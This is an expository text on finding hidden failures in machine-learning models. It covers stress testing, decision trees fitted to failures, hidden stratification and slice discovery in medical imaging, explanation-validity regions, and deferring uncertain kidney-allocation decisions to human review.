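A stress test can find only the kinds of failure that its simulator allows. The simulated sensors in these experiments had no noise, so the program could not find a near-collision caused by a faulty sensor reading. When it found no near-collision, the researchers could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one.

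### Fitting a tree to the failures

A stress test may produce hundreds of failures, and a certifier needs to know what they have in common. Developers can fit a decision tree to the label "failed" or "did not fail" instead of to the model's outputs. A tree that imitates the braking model's outputs splits first on the time to collision, because ordinary braking dominates the calculation. That is no longer true when the tree is fitted to the failures in a million ordinary cases, so it splits first on the flag, which reduces impurity about 1,100 times as much as the time to collision does.

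The tree still needs failures to learn from, and 10,000 ordinary cases would probably contain none. If the flag were on in half of the cases, about 500 would be failures, and the tree would put them all in one leaf. Developers also need to know the right answer in every case, which is easy for "brake if a collision is under 2 seconds away" but hard for many medical decisions.

*Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2017) used this approach to sort near-collisions from an earlier round of aircraft stress tests. The data covered 10,000 simulated encounters, of which 863 were near-collisions. Each encounter was recorded as 77 quantities over 50 seconds. An ordinary decision tree might test the climb rate at second 17 and miss the same manoeuvre two seconds later. The trees in this study could instead test whether a condition held "at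 some point" or "for all time", and the fitting procedure penalised long tests.

The best version classified 95.9% of encounters correctly on average, though always answering "no near-collision" would be right 91.4% of the time. Its accuracy averaged over the two classes, however, was 90.5%, compared with 57.8% for a random forest.

One tree divided the encounters into 16 groups, six of which were near-collisions. In one group, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an instruction, so following the instruction brought them closer together. In another, they crossed safely, received no warning, and then turned back towards each other. The smallest group contained two encounters, in which one aircraft suddenly accelerated towards the other at the last moment. An ordinary minimum of 20 cases per leaf would have prevented the tree from separating this group. Two cases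 are weak evidence for a rule, but engineers already knew that such manoeuvres were dangerous.

### Poor performance hidden inside a broad class

Medical images rarely come with a list of everything that might matter. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied what happens when one label covers several kinds of case in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). For example, "fracture" might include obvious breaks and hairline cracks. If 5% of fractures were hairline cracks, a model that caught only 40% of them but 96% of the obvious breaks would still catch 93% of fractures overall. The paper reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. The researchers looked for these subsets by adding finer labels, examining the errors for patterns, and using software to group similar images.

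The software approach is now called slice discovery. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, applied it to a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They described each image with numbers from CLIP, a general-purpose image model, and added the X-ray model's prediction. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the images into 15 groups and measured the X-ray model's performance in each.

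Accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across groups of patients defined by recorded facts such as age, race or other illnesses, and from 61% to 92% across the groups the algorithm discovered. The algorithm used the model's predictions to form its groups, and the worst one consisted almost entirely of images the model had classified as positive. Its 61% accuracy therefore mainly shows how often the model's positive predictions were correct.

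A more important group contained many men with a high body-mass index. The model was right about 89% of this group's images but detected only about 10% of the enlarged hearts. The 10% figure is rough because the group had few enlarged hearts. Even so, a hospital could reasonably send these patients' X-rays to a specialist, as Bissoto and colleagues suggest. They suggest the same for failing groups that nobody can explain.

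An earlier paper by the same team, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), reports finding a group of 738 images on which a model was right only 5% of the time. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that such groups may mean nothing to a doctor, which can make them hard to act on. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant differences in how images were taken, so software that groups images by a network's internal features may miss the differences that cause the failures.

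### How many planted failures the tools find

Researchers usually test these tools by planting failures in a model because, as *HiBug2* (2025) notes, nobody has a list of the true failing groups in a real one. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) measured the share of planted groups that each tool found. More recent papers usually report precision instead, counting how many of the ten images most typical of a discovered group belong to the planted one. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that tools may split or merge the planted groups, so the share found depends on how researchers match discovered groups to planted ones.

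The table includes results from *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) and *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Measure | Existing tools | New tool in the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images, 2022 | planted groups found | 43% to 79% | 88% |
| Photographs, 2022 | planted groups found | 9% to 38% | 48% |
| Rare groups, 2025 | precision of top ten | 18% to 53% | 61% |
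| Four image datasets, 2026 | precision of top ten | 0% to 86% | 78% to 100% |

The new tool did best in nearly every comparison, but it may not stay ahead. PlaneSpot did best in 2022 but had the lowest score on rare groups in 2025. In the 2022 tests, tools did worse when a model had several failing groups, and most did worse when the groups were more specific and therefore rarer.

The 2026 scores are impressive, but Konforti and colleagues obtained them on concept bottleneck models, which make decisions from named concepts. Their tool needs concept labels that can describe the failure, so it could not name a sensor fault as the cause if no concept corresponded to one. High precision also doesn't mean that a tool has found most of the failures, since ten good examples are enough for a perfect score.

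The planted groups are also much more common than the braking failure. One of the rarer combinations in the 2026 tests, men with blond hair and no big nose, occurred about 1.5% of the time. The smallest group in the chest X-ray study had 223 images, or 1% of the test set. A tool that looks for clusters can do little with a single failure in 100,000 cases, so a carmaker should run it on tests that deliberately create rare conditions.

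### Relying on an explanation only where it holds

A certifier who can't find every failure can limit the cases for which anyone relies on an explanation. Dhurandhar and colleagues use their search to estimate how far from a given case its explanation still holds. They look for the largest w that satisfies:

1 − |b(x) − e(x)| ≥ θ, for every x within w of the case on every feature

Here b is the black-box model, e is the explanation and θ is the lowest acceptable match between them. The software starts with a small box around the case and tests up to Q inputs inside it. It then tries a larger box if the match is at least θ for all of them, and a smaller one otherwise.

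The software spreads its tries over the box without regard to how often each input occurs in the data, which helps with rare conditions. If a share F of the box is nearly as bad as its worst point, random tries will find part of that share with a probability of at least:

1 − exp(−Q × F)

Suppose a box contains only imminent collisions and the software turns the fault flag on in half of its tries. F is then 0.5, and ten tries have at least a 99% chance of revealing the braking failure. But if the failure needed one particular combination of 20 flags, F would be about one in a million, and even 10,000 tries would guarantee only a 1% chance of revealing it. The certifier doesn't know F in advance. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the same tries, but the estimate gives little assurance if none of those tries came near the failure.

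With too few tries, the search can overestimate the size of the region. In a test with ten features and a correct w of 0.1, one version of the search returned 0.142 after ten tries per box and 0.1 after 10,000. Measuring the region is still better than assuming one, especially since Burger found in 2026 that a local surrogate can match the black box least closely right next to the case it explains.

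An applicant could program the system to switch to a fallback when a case falls outside the region. A hospital can ask a doctor, but a driver can't take over and brake within 2 seconds, so the car would have to react as soon as the fault flag came on, perhaps by warning the driver and limiting its speed.

### Handing doubtful cases to a person

Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, tested a system that helps decide how to place kidneys from deceased donors and hands over cases when its models are uncertain or disagree. US organisations normally offer a kidney to patients in a fixed order, but a kidney that many patients refuse may spoil before anyone accepts it. The system recommends considering departing from this order if a kidney is unlikely to be accepted within the first 100 offers.

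The researchers treated losing a usable kidney as twice as bad as departing from the order unnecessarily. If p is the probability of early acceptance, the expected loss is 1 − p for keeping to the order and 0.5p for departing from it. The two are equal when p is 2/3.

Two readable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest, each estimate p with a 99% confidence interval. Each model recommends an action only if its whole interval lies on one side of 2/3. If one model recommends an action and the other abstains, the system follows the recommendation. If both abstain or they recommend opposite actions, the system sends the kidney for review. In the study, a black-box XGBoost model stood in for the human reviewer.

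| What the models did | Test kidneys | Share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both recommended the same action | 17,121 | 79.4% | 84.9% |
| Only the tree recommended an action | 1,689 | 7.8% | 56.5% |
| Only the rules recommended an action | 1,371 | 6.4% | 60.6% |
| The system handed the kidney over | 1,393 | 6.5% | 70.4% (XGBoost) |

The models recommended opposite actions for 350 of the kidneys that the system handed over for review. Accuracy was much higher when both models recommended the same action. When one model decided alone, which happened for 14.2% of kidneys, it was right not much more than half the time. A cautious hospital might have a person review those kidneys too, which would raise the share reviewed to about a fifth.

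But the accuracy figures imply about 4,300 errors in all, and most of them, about 2,600, concerned kidneys on which the two models agreed. Both models had learned from the same historical records, so they could make the same mistakes. The researchers had also left out donors whose kidneys staff had placed out of order, and those donors may have included some of the hardest cases.

Agreement between models is even weaker evidence about rare conditions. Suppose a carmaker trains two readable models to predict what the braking network does, using the same 10,000 driving cases, all with the fault flag off. Both would learn that the network brakes when a collision is under 2 seconds away. If the network then braked in 1,000 out of 1,000 further such cases with the flag off, each model could report a 99% confidence interval of 99.3% to 100% for how often the network brakes. When the flag came on,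 both models would apply the same rule and be wrong. The system would not hand the case over, because both would still report the same high confidence.

Evidence from outside the shared data can expose such mistakes. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare 113 of the models' rules with medical research. The agent advised keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of those eight concerned donors with sudden kidney damage. Both models were trained on data from years when patients and their doctors often refused such kidneys, but recent studies suggest that many of them work well once transplanted. The audit was exploratory, and doctors would need to check the agent's advice. For the braking model, a single test with the flag on and an obstacle ahead would provide the missing evidence.
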